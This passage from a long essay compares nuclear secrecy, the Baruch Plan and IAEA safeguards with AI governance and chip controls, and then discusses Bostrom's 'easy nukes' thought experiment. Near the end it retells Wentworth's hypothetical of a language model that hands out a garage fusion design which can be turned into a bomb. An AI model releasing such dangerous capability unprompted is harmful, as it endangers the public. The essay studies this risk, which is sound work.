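Nine months later Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded that graphite would not work. The Germans relied on heavy water instead, a choice Ord thinks Szilard's secrecy probably forced on them. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that produced it. Weart writes that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

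Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They reconstructed Bothe's experiment, in which neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite bricks. Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons as an area, measured here in millibarns, and Bothe calculated it from

absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²)

where N is the number of atoms per unit of volume, S measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons, and L is the diffusion length, which measures how far they spread before the graphite absorbs them. Bothe found L to be about 36 centimetres and the absorption to be 9.2 millibarns. After subtracting what he took to be the effect of impurities, he got 7.5 for pure carbon. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8.

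Bothe's value for S was about a fifth too low. With the modern value, his measurement gives 7.7 millibarns for his graphite. He had also underestimated the graphite's impurities, and subtracting them in full leaves about 3.2 for pure carbon. But Fermi used almost the same wrong value for S. His secret result, 3.0, was close to the true value only because other errors happened to cancel out. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

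The bigger difference was in the graphite. Bothe's sample had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, while the best graphite in Fermi's first reactor had 1.4. American manufacturers had found an unusually pure coke, the raw material of graphite, from an oil company in Pennsylvania. Even then, k reached only 0.995 in a test pile in May 1942, just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. German industry could no longer import American coke and needed its own for steel.

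Park and colleagues show that some Germans did discover the error, although Ord writes that they never did. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941, and the army's review of February 1942 acknowledged it but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

They are persuasive about the materials, but less so about what the Germans would have done with Fermi's figure. The army's effort to find purer graphite depended partly on how promising graphite seemed. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German programme, that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. But Soviet physicists published a good assessment of graphite in 1940, and according to Ord the Germans apparently never noticed it. The secrecy probably hindered Germany little here, although nobody can rule out a larger effect.

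### What Soviet physicists learned

The censorship itself gave the Soviets evidence of an American bomb project. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on uranium. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. Ord, who does not name Flerov, dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and doubts that the Americans could realistically have prevented it. They could perhaps have kept publishing harmless papers under the same names, but that would have taken time from scientists who were already scarce.

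Soviet intelligence had better sources by then. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, had passed on a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Other agents followed, including Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The table compares when Western scientists had an idea with when it reached the Soviets, using Ord's dates.

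| Idea | In the West | In the Soviet Union | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is feasible (MAUD report) | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Spacing the uranium out in the moderator lets natural uranium work | July 1939 | March 1943 | 3 years 8 months |
| Reactors can make plutonium for bombs | May 1940 | March 1943 | 2 years 10 months |
| Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | July 1945 (first test) | By October 1945 | 3 months or less |

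Ord estimates that key ideas leaked within two months to two years. Two of the delays in the table are longer, but the Soviet programme was tiny at the time, with about twenty scientists in 1943, and might not have made much use of the ideas. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in all.

By bombing Hiroshima, the Americans themselves revealed the most valuable secret to every government, which was that an atomic bomb worked. Until then, a government had to decide whether to spend enormous sums on something that might fail. Days later, on 12 August 1945, the Americans also published the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had built the bomb. General Groves knew that his scientists would soon disperse and talk. By releasing much of the information, he could define clearly what remained secret and prosecute anyone who disclosed it.

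The report left out implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by crushing the plutonium with explosives. But its first version included one sentence about reactor poisoning, the problem that had shut down the Hanford reactor in 1944. The editors removed that sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed that the sentence was missing and realised that the problem was important.

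### How much time secrecy bought

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, four years and six weeks after the Trinity test. If spying saved one to two years, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet test until about 1950 or 1951. Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much of what Fuchs had stolen, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. Both countries had to build reactors and chemical plants, and the Soviet Union was also short of uranium. According to the head of the Soviet programme, uranium captured in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year.

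Secrecy about individual results gained even less time against Germany. German physicists worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, only two months after Turner. Their ignorance of how large the American project had become may have mattered more. Ord thinks they would very likely have expanded their own programme in 1942 if they had known. Instead, the German army gave it up that year.

Grace is similarly cautious. According to MIRI's summary, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz describes her overall finding as "at best limited or ambiguous success". Grace also credits the failed appeal of 1939 with encouraging later secrecy. Wellerstein told her that the appeal had given physicists their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds, which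 grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

Ord draws the lesson from the spying that AI safety research has to happen alongside the rest of AI research. Some people have proposed developing more powerful AI first and turning to safety just before it reaches general intelligence. He argues that this would fail even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, because ideas would leak, rivals would be just behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

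Ord acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, especially a supply of educated people in Britain and America who spied out of conviction. He is also rather quick to infer that a rival who obtains leaked ideas will be close behind. The Soviet leadership had a detailed bomb design within months of Trinity but still needed almost four more years to build a bomb. An AI developer that learned a rival's methods would likewise need chips and data before it could use them. But a thief who took the model weights could skip most of that work, while Soviet spies could not give their country a similar shortcut by copying documents. Ord's conclusion still holds if the lead lasts several years, because nobody knows how long the safety work would take.

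### What secrecy cost

Secrecy also left people inside the programmes less well informed. German officials gave reports only to people they thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron in his graphite. The head of the American uranium committee filed away the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists, until a visitor from Britain came to ask what had happened to it. When physicists calculated that a bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire, nobody outside the project could check their work.

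Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and called the role of secrecy "important, and perhaps harmful". As Hatz reports, they found that secrecy can badly damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation requires, and they count it among the reasons support for the Baruch Plan for international control faded. Wartime relations with the Soviet Union show how secrecy can damage trust. The Americans and British were secretly buying up the world's uranium while the Soviet Union was still their ally. Soviet agents found out, which gave Moscow evidence that its partners were working against it.

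Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, wrote to President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Through spying, he argued, Russia would benefit from American progress, while America would learn little in return. He thought the real secret was in the details of construction and manufacture. According to a passage from Wellerstein that Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes, Oppenheimer likewise believed that international control had to rest on something other than secrecy, and he chose uranium because nobody can make an atomic bomb from knowledge alone.

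## International control of nuclear material as a model for AI

### From secrets to uranium

Oppenheimer got the chance to turn this belief into policy in January 1946. The American Secretary of State had formed a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. Oppenheimer was the group's physicist, and its chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. After about seven weeks, the group set out its plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

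The plan relied on controlling uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more common metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. The consultants wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if people could soon expect to get atomic energy from clay or iron.

The consultants unanimously gave up their starting idea for controlling uranium, which was that countries would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. Work on power and work on bombs share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. A single plant for concentrating uranium-235 might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. Few able people would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their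 own would also fall behind, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants proposed international ownership instead. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and supply countries with fuel for power stations. This would make cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine not run by the authority would be a violation, even if a country claimed it was for peaceful purposes, so the rest of the world would have warning before anyone had made anything from the ore. The authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, others would still have some.

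The plan contained two technical mistakes. The consultants thought fusion on Earth would be impossible for the foreseeable future, but the United States achieved it in a bomb less than seven years later. This mistake would have done little harm, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. The consultants also relied on "denaturing" fissile material so that it could fuel a reactor but not a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is not technically possible. The plan would therefore have given individual nations material they could use in bombs.

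### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission and told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Baruch had kept the international authority but made the plan tougher. Violators would face certain punishment, and the great powers could not veto it in the Security Council. A survey of Soviet uranium would come first, and private companies would keep the mining and refining.

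Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making, holding or using atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws. The Security Council veto would remain, and measures to check compliance would come later.

Each side wanted the other to make the first major concession. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before any inspections. Neither government changed its position in six months of debate. The commission approved the American proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, but the proposals could not take effect without Soviet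 agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin was building a bomb of his own. The American government, which was rapidly sending its soldiers home, saw the bomb as its way to counter the Soviet army in Europe. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts a rare private exchange in which a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

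The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. If a country broke the agreement and started building bombs, the only serious penalty would be a threat of war, which other countries could make without a Security Council vote.

A fairer plan might have failed too, but the unfairness of this one gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. The world's stock of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude from the plan's failure that rivals in AI will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead.

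### How safeguards work

The agency that countries did agree on is much weaker. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to draw public attention away from the military atom and to shape the new world order. The agency runs no mines or power stations. Countries keep their own uranium and inspectors check what they do with it, which is close to the arrangement the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had thought hopeless.

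The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave the inspectors far more to check. Countries began signing it in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, known as safeguards, of all its nuclear material. In return, the five promise to share peaceful technology and to work towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

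Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping:

1. A country declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it.
2. Inspectors count and weigh the material, measure its radiation and take samples.
3. Between visits, cameras and tamper-proof seals show whether anyone has moved it.
4. For each plant, the inspectors work out how much is missing from the books.

missing = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

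5. If they can't explain a gap, or a country keeps them out, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

The agency judges how large a gap matters by using a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make a bomb. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) gives the figures as 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235. These include an allowance for losses in manufacture; the Nagasaki bomb held only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency's traditional goal is to detect a missing significant quantity within a month if the material could go almost directly into a bomb.

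This is fairly easy in a store of sealed containers but much harder in a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. A large plant may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the operators can measure the plutonium only to within 1%, the yearly balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore have to take stock more often and rely heavily on the cameras and seals.

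For a long time the inspectors checked only what countries had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme through the 1980s, and the agency learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 many countries have accepted a stricter agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, still call the safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and say the agency helped to reverse every violation it found except North Korea's. They counted Iran as a success "thus far", but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants.

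### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

| State | First test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France, China | 1945 to 1964 | Recognised nuclear-weapon states |
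| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

India took the plutonium for its first nuclear test from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea built much of its programme while it was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases show that a determined government can get a bomb, even if it is fairly poor and under heavy sanctions.

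The spread of nuclear weapons has slowed. Five countries tested one in the first two decades, four more acquired weapons they still have over the next four decades, and no country has joined them since 2006. Far more countries could build a bomb now than in 1963, so the slowdown can't be due to a lack of know-how. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Libya gave up their weapons programmes.

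The treaty is only part of the reason for that. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. Many other countries never saw much use for a bomb. Kennedy's figure was also a warning rather than a careful forecast, so the lower actual number is weaker evidence of the treaty's success than it seems. Controls on nuclear material made a bomb slow and expensive to build and the attempt hard to hide, which gave other governments time to apply pressure. This keeps n, the number of actors, low in the earlier formula for the chance that at least one of them releases something. If each nuclear state had an independent 1% risk per year, the annual chance of at least one release would be 22% with 25 states, compared with 8.6% with nine.

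This record is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can contain a powerful technology. It fits the more modest claim that containment is hard, because four countries acquired nuclear weapons despite decades of work, the backing of the strongest states, and a material that is rare and detectable. It also counts against the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' expectation that national rivalry would destroy any system that relied on inspection. They did not foresee that the United States and the Soviet Union would share an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

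Limits on the arsenals of existing nuclear powers have done worse. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*). New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and expects the long decline in that number to reverse. The expiry of New START weakens the bargain behind the NPT, in which the nuclear powers promised to move towards disarmament. In May 2026, the NPT's members ended a review conference without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

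### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified before the US Senate in May 2023. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also proposed a similar agency for AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited the IAEA as a model when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). An IAEA for AI might set safety standards, do research, and check that developers keep their agreements.

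Hatz finds that most scholars who examine the idea also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI changes faster than international bodies do. Many of these scholars therefore suggest combining parts of several institutions. Governments have so far chosen a milder approach. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence but has no inspectors. The panel is closer to what Afina and Lewis recommended, a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

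In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The way nuclear safeguards work supports putting domestic governance first, because IAEA inspectors check accounts that a national authority already keeps. Few countries have an authority that knows which AI systems are being trained and by whom.

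Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", borrows from Eisenhower's speech and from the bargain in the NPT. As Hatz describes it, member countries would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries outside the group. Without the promise of benefits, the plan would be only an embargo, and outsiders would have a strong reason to build their own supply. But this promise is harder to keep than Eisenhower's was, because a country that gets full access to a leading AI model also gets much of what makes the model dangerous, while a supplier of reactors can share electricity and keep enrichment to itself.

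### Where chips resemble uranium

O'Keefe's plan, like several others, treats advanced computer chips as the AI equivalent of uranium. The comparison works well up to a point, because training a leading model requires a great many chips. Chips are also physical objects that factories can number and customs officers can seize, unlike data and algorithms, which can travel over the internet.

The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of uranium. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production, which depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Uranium ore, by contrast, turned out to be plentiful, and prospectors have found it on every inhabited continent. Enriched uranium is harder to get, so it is the closer parallel to an advanced chip, and TSMC's factories correspond to enrichment plants.

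Chip controls can also tolerate larger losses than nuclear safeguards can. Safeguards have to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium because that is enough for a bomb. A leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips to train, so a few hundred smuggled chips would help little.

### Where the comparison fails

Detection is the first difficulty. Nuclear materials have measurable signatures, and inspectors can find evidence of enrichment in a few particles of dust, but chips give off no radiation. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips into China despite tight controls. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but an inspector can't tell from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or running a film recommendation system.

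The threshold for computing also changes over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in fifty years, but Kamel notes that a significant quantity of computing will always depend on the state of the algorithms. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today, better methods halve the computing it needs every year, and chips double in speed every two years. After five years, the capability needs 1/32 as much computing and each chip is 5.7 times as fast, so about 550 chips are enough. The smuggler's few hundred chips would then be a large share of the total needed. The regulator can lower the threshold each year, but will then have to monitor more and more ordinary businesses.

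Companies can also design around a fixed limit. After the United States restricted exports of its most powerful chips in 2022, Nvidia made versions for China that stayed just below the limit. A bomb-maker cannot design around the physical requirements of a nuclear weapon in this way. Developers can also rent chips in another country and use them remotely, which is impossible with uranium. An American rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap in the chip controls.

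The most serious difference is that a finished model is easy to copy. A country with one bomb has to make more plutonium to get a second, but someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model bypasses most chip controls. Chips still limit how many copies a person can run and how fast, so controlling them would help if the danger came from millions of AI agents working together, but would offer little protection if a single copy could do the damage.

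Finally, restrictions encourage substitutes. AI Frontiers predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up in chipmaking and describes export controls as a way to gain time. Nuclear controls also gained time, but no country could replace scarce uranium-235 with another natural material that sustains a chain reaction.

Chip controls can still be useful. Mauricio Baker, whose study Hatz reviews, thinks that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying compliance with nuclear ones, if verification focuses on hardware and engineers develop the methods in advance. Such a system would control who can train the most expensive models, which would be useful for as long as those are the dangerous ones.

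### A general-purpose technology made by private firms

Even good controls on chips may rest on a mistaken comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Kahn and Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, whereas nuclear technology has one dominant military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one changes how others treat that country. The value of AI instead rises gradually with its quality, so there is no single step for a treaty to forbid. They allow that superintelligence might create one, but consider it unproven.

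Zaidi and Dafoe add that the value of nuclear weapons levels off. Once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack, more warheads bring little benefit, and it can safely accept limits. AI has no obvious point at which its value levels off. A government that expects every improvement in AI to bring more wealth and military strength will find it much harder to stop developing it.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in who controls it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, a piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, count 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. In 1946 a handful of governments could have agreed on nuclear controls among themselves. Klyman and Piliero would rather limit behaviour than capability. They cite the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted how warships manoeuvred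 near one another but not how many each side had.

Klyman and Piliero also claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help to design a medicine or a nerve agent. They are right about AI but overstate how clear the nuclear line is. They describe extracting plutonium from used fuel as having no peaceful purpose, yet France has done it for decades to fuel its power stations. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where the line lay. Governments drew that line through years of negotiation, and they could try to draw one for AI, though it would have to separate peaceful from military uses across a much larger part of the economy.

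Afina and Lewis objected in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI poses an existential risk, and they feared that talk of one would distract from harms already under way. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but no event has demonstrated their danger as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that such an event may not be enough, because the delegates of 1946 knew what the bomb had done and still failed to agree on international control.

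The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more worried about governments than about proliferation. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Patel, 2026) responds to the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If AI is like a bomb, he argues, the state can claim the right to take it over. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation, which free societies handled by banning or regulating particular dangerous uses, without letting the state requisition every factory. He also fears that a government could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish models that criticise it. He would accept a different rule if only one organisation could build overwhelmingly powerful AI, but he expects many competitors.

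That fear is well founded, and anyone who proposes a powerful regulator needs an answer to it. But his historical example partly undermines his argument. He lists nuclear weapons among the products of industrialisation, and governments went beyond banning their use by controlling the materials and plants, while leaving the rest of industry alone. Chemistry is also a general-purpose field, and an international treaty restricts certain ingredients of chemical weapons and requires inspections of factories that handle them. AI's generality is therefore a strong argument against international ownership of the whole field, but a much weaker one against controls on a small dangerous part of it. Whether AI has such a part depends on how long the most dangerous capabilities remain confined to a few very expensive systems.

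### Uses that need no close resemblance

Most of these critics assume that the point of the analogy is to copy nuclear institutions. Hatz found that many of the 43 works in the review use the analogy for other purposes.

The nuclear analogy provides concepts that help even in describing how AI differs from nuclear technology. For example, Stafford and colleagues combined theories of arms races and patent races. Their model suggests that investment in safety can sometimes raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Nuclear history also offers warnings about trying to lock in a lead and reasons why an agency like the IAEA would struggle with software.

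Hatz shows convincingly that scholars use the analogy in these ways, but not that it improves their reasoning. Hatz's review included only works that take nuclear history seriously and derive recommendations from it, so it was less likely to include people who found the comparison useless. Borrowed concepts can also do harm. McNamara observes that leaders who describe AI as an arms race intensify the competition, although most scholars in Hatz's review reject that description for AI as a whole.

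The history also makes people willing to discuss a wider range of options. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control for new technologies. They also propose an "NPT+", in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, subject to rules on its use and a duty to share the benefits. Zaidi and Dafoe found that such plans, which sound naive in ordinary times, become respectable when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis, as in 1945. That opportunity was short. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants first met more than five months after Hiroshima, and the negotiations had failed by the end of 1946. Governments that wait for an AI disaster before working out how to count chips or inspect a data centre may have just as little time.

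## A thought experiment in which atomic bombs are easy to make

The consultants who planned international control in 1946 wrote that their task would be far harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines a world like that. In his "easy nukes" scenario, Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In a "very easy" variant, even someone of little intelligence can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon.

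Szilard can't persuade many physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he and Einstein convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover independently that atomic bombs are easy to make.

The government could then try to remove the materials, but it couldn't do without metal. A ban on glass would leave broken pieces across the landscape, and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious to destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police might execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight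 nuclear civil wars until nobody can put a bomb together.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

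The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

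The semi-anarchic default condition roughly describes the world today. States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would badly harm themselves by doing so.

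Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The hypothesis is hard to test. It sets no date by which a catastrophic invention must appear, so no number of harmless inventions could refute it. Nor can we learn much from having survived so far, since nobody would be around to record an invention that had killed everyone. This second problem is less serious for Bostrom's lower threshold, because a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave plenty of witnesses, and no invention has yet caused one.

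Easily made bombs are only one of the dangers he considers. A new weapon might make it safe for a state to strike first. Millions of people might each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or an experiment might accidentally destroy the world because of a hidden flaw.

### Police, persuasion and the Panopticon

If atomic bombs were easy to make, the expected number of attacks would depend on how many people could make one, what share of them would try to use it, and what share of those the police failed to stop. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. At a rate of one in a million, there would be 8,000 attackers if all eight billion people could make a bomb, and the police would have to stop 7,999 of them to limit the attacks to one. If only 100,000 people could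 make one, the expected number of attacks would be 0.1, even without police.

The first of four remedies Bostrom considers is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in itself, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because it could make enrichment plants smaller and cheaper. In 2025 an American company applied for a licence to build a laser enrichment plant in Kentucky.

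The second remedy is to change what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy bombs by only 5% or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would need in order to devastate civilisation. The answer could be one, or thousands. If every power of ten is equally likely over a range of three powers, halving the number of attackers makes a difference in

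log 2 / log 1,000 = 0.10

or 10% of cases. Over six powers of ten it makes a difference in 5%.

That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI programs interpret the recordings as they come in and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

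Global governance is necessary because a state that watches its citizens can still launch an attack itself. Global governance would also deal with a state that refused to watch its citizens. If one person with a virus could kill billions, one such state would be enough to endanger everyone.

### What nature contributed

Bostrom writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." The difficulty comes from uranium's natural properties. Uranium-235 is rare, and the uranium-238 that makes up almost all the rest is chemically the same and only about 1% heavier, so separating the two takes a large and expensive plant.

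The share of uranium-235 that humans found in natural uranium depended on when they happened to appear. Uranium-235 decays about six times as fast as uranium-238, so its share has been falling since the Earth formed. The two half-lives imply that it made up nearly 4% of natural uranium two billion years ago, enough for chain reactions to start by themselves in ore deposits at Oklo in Gabon. When the Earth was new, it made up nearly a quarter, which inspectors today would class as highly enriched.

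The thought experiment changes only how hard atomic bombs are to make and leaves human beings as they are. Secrecy, treaties and police coped reasonably well with real nuclear weapons, but in this scenario they fail completely. This suggests that nuclear containment owes much of its success to the scarcity of fissile material, on which safeguards depend.

Politics is still part of the explanation, since many countries could afford a bomb and don't have one. Scarcity better explains why, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or private person has ever had a nuclear weapon.

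### A generator in the garage

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a more innocent route to the same disaster in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). A user asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, the user posts the plans online, and the world soon has clean power. The user never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have answered yes. Eventually people discover this, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

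Some people hope to make AI safe by limiting it to actions that humans can undo, but Wentworth points out that sharing information is irreversible and that an AI that shares none is nearly useless. He also argues that safety can't depend on users asking the right questions, because powerful AI is most valuable for problems that its users don't fully understand. Designers should build the safety check in, because they have to get it right only once, while users would have to get it right every time. Some table saws, for example, have a blade that stops when it touches skin.

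A commenter on the post replied that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned from mistakes, and that the same could happen with AI. But learning from mistakes may be too slow if one mistake is enough to cause a disaster. If the chance of a disastrous release is 10% in the first year and falls by a fifth each year after that, the chance that one ever happens is still about 40%.

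Another commenter objected that getting a design isn't the only obstacle to building a bomb. A truck driver had built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, yet such bombs aren't going off everywhere. The copy was harmless because it had no enriched uranium. Wentworth's story therefore works only if the materials are also easy to get.

Known designs for fusion reactors can't explode like a bomb, but a real garage generator could be used to make plutonium for one. A user who asked only whether the generator could explode would miss this danger. Fusing deuterium and tritium releases neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium-239. A generator producing three kilowatts of heat, roughly enough for one house, could make at most 13 grams of plutonium a year. Making enough for a Nagasaki bomb in a year would take about 450 of these generators, though a single 1.4-megawatt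 generator might be enough.

### Why technologies spread

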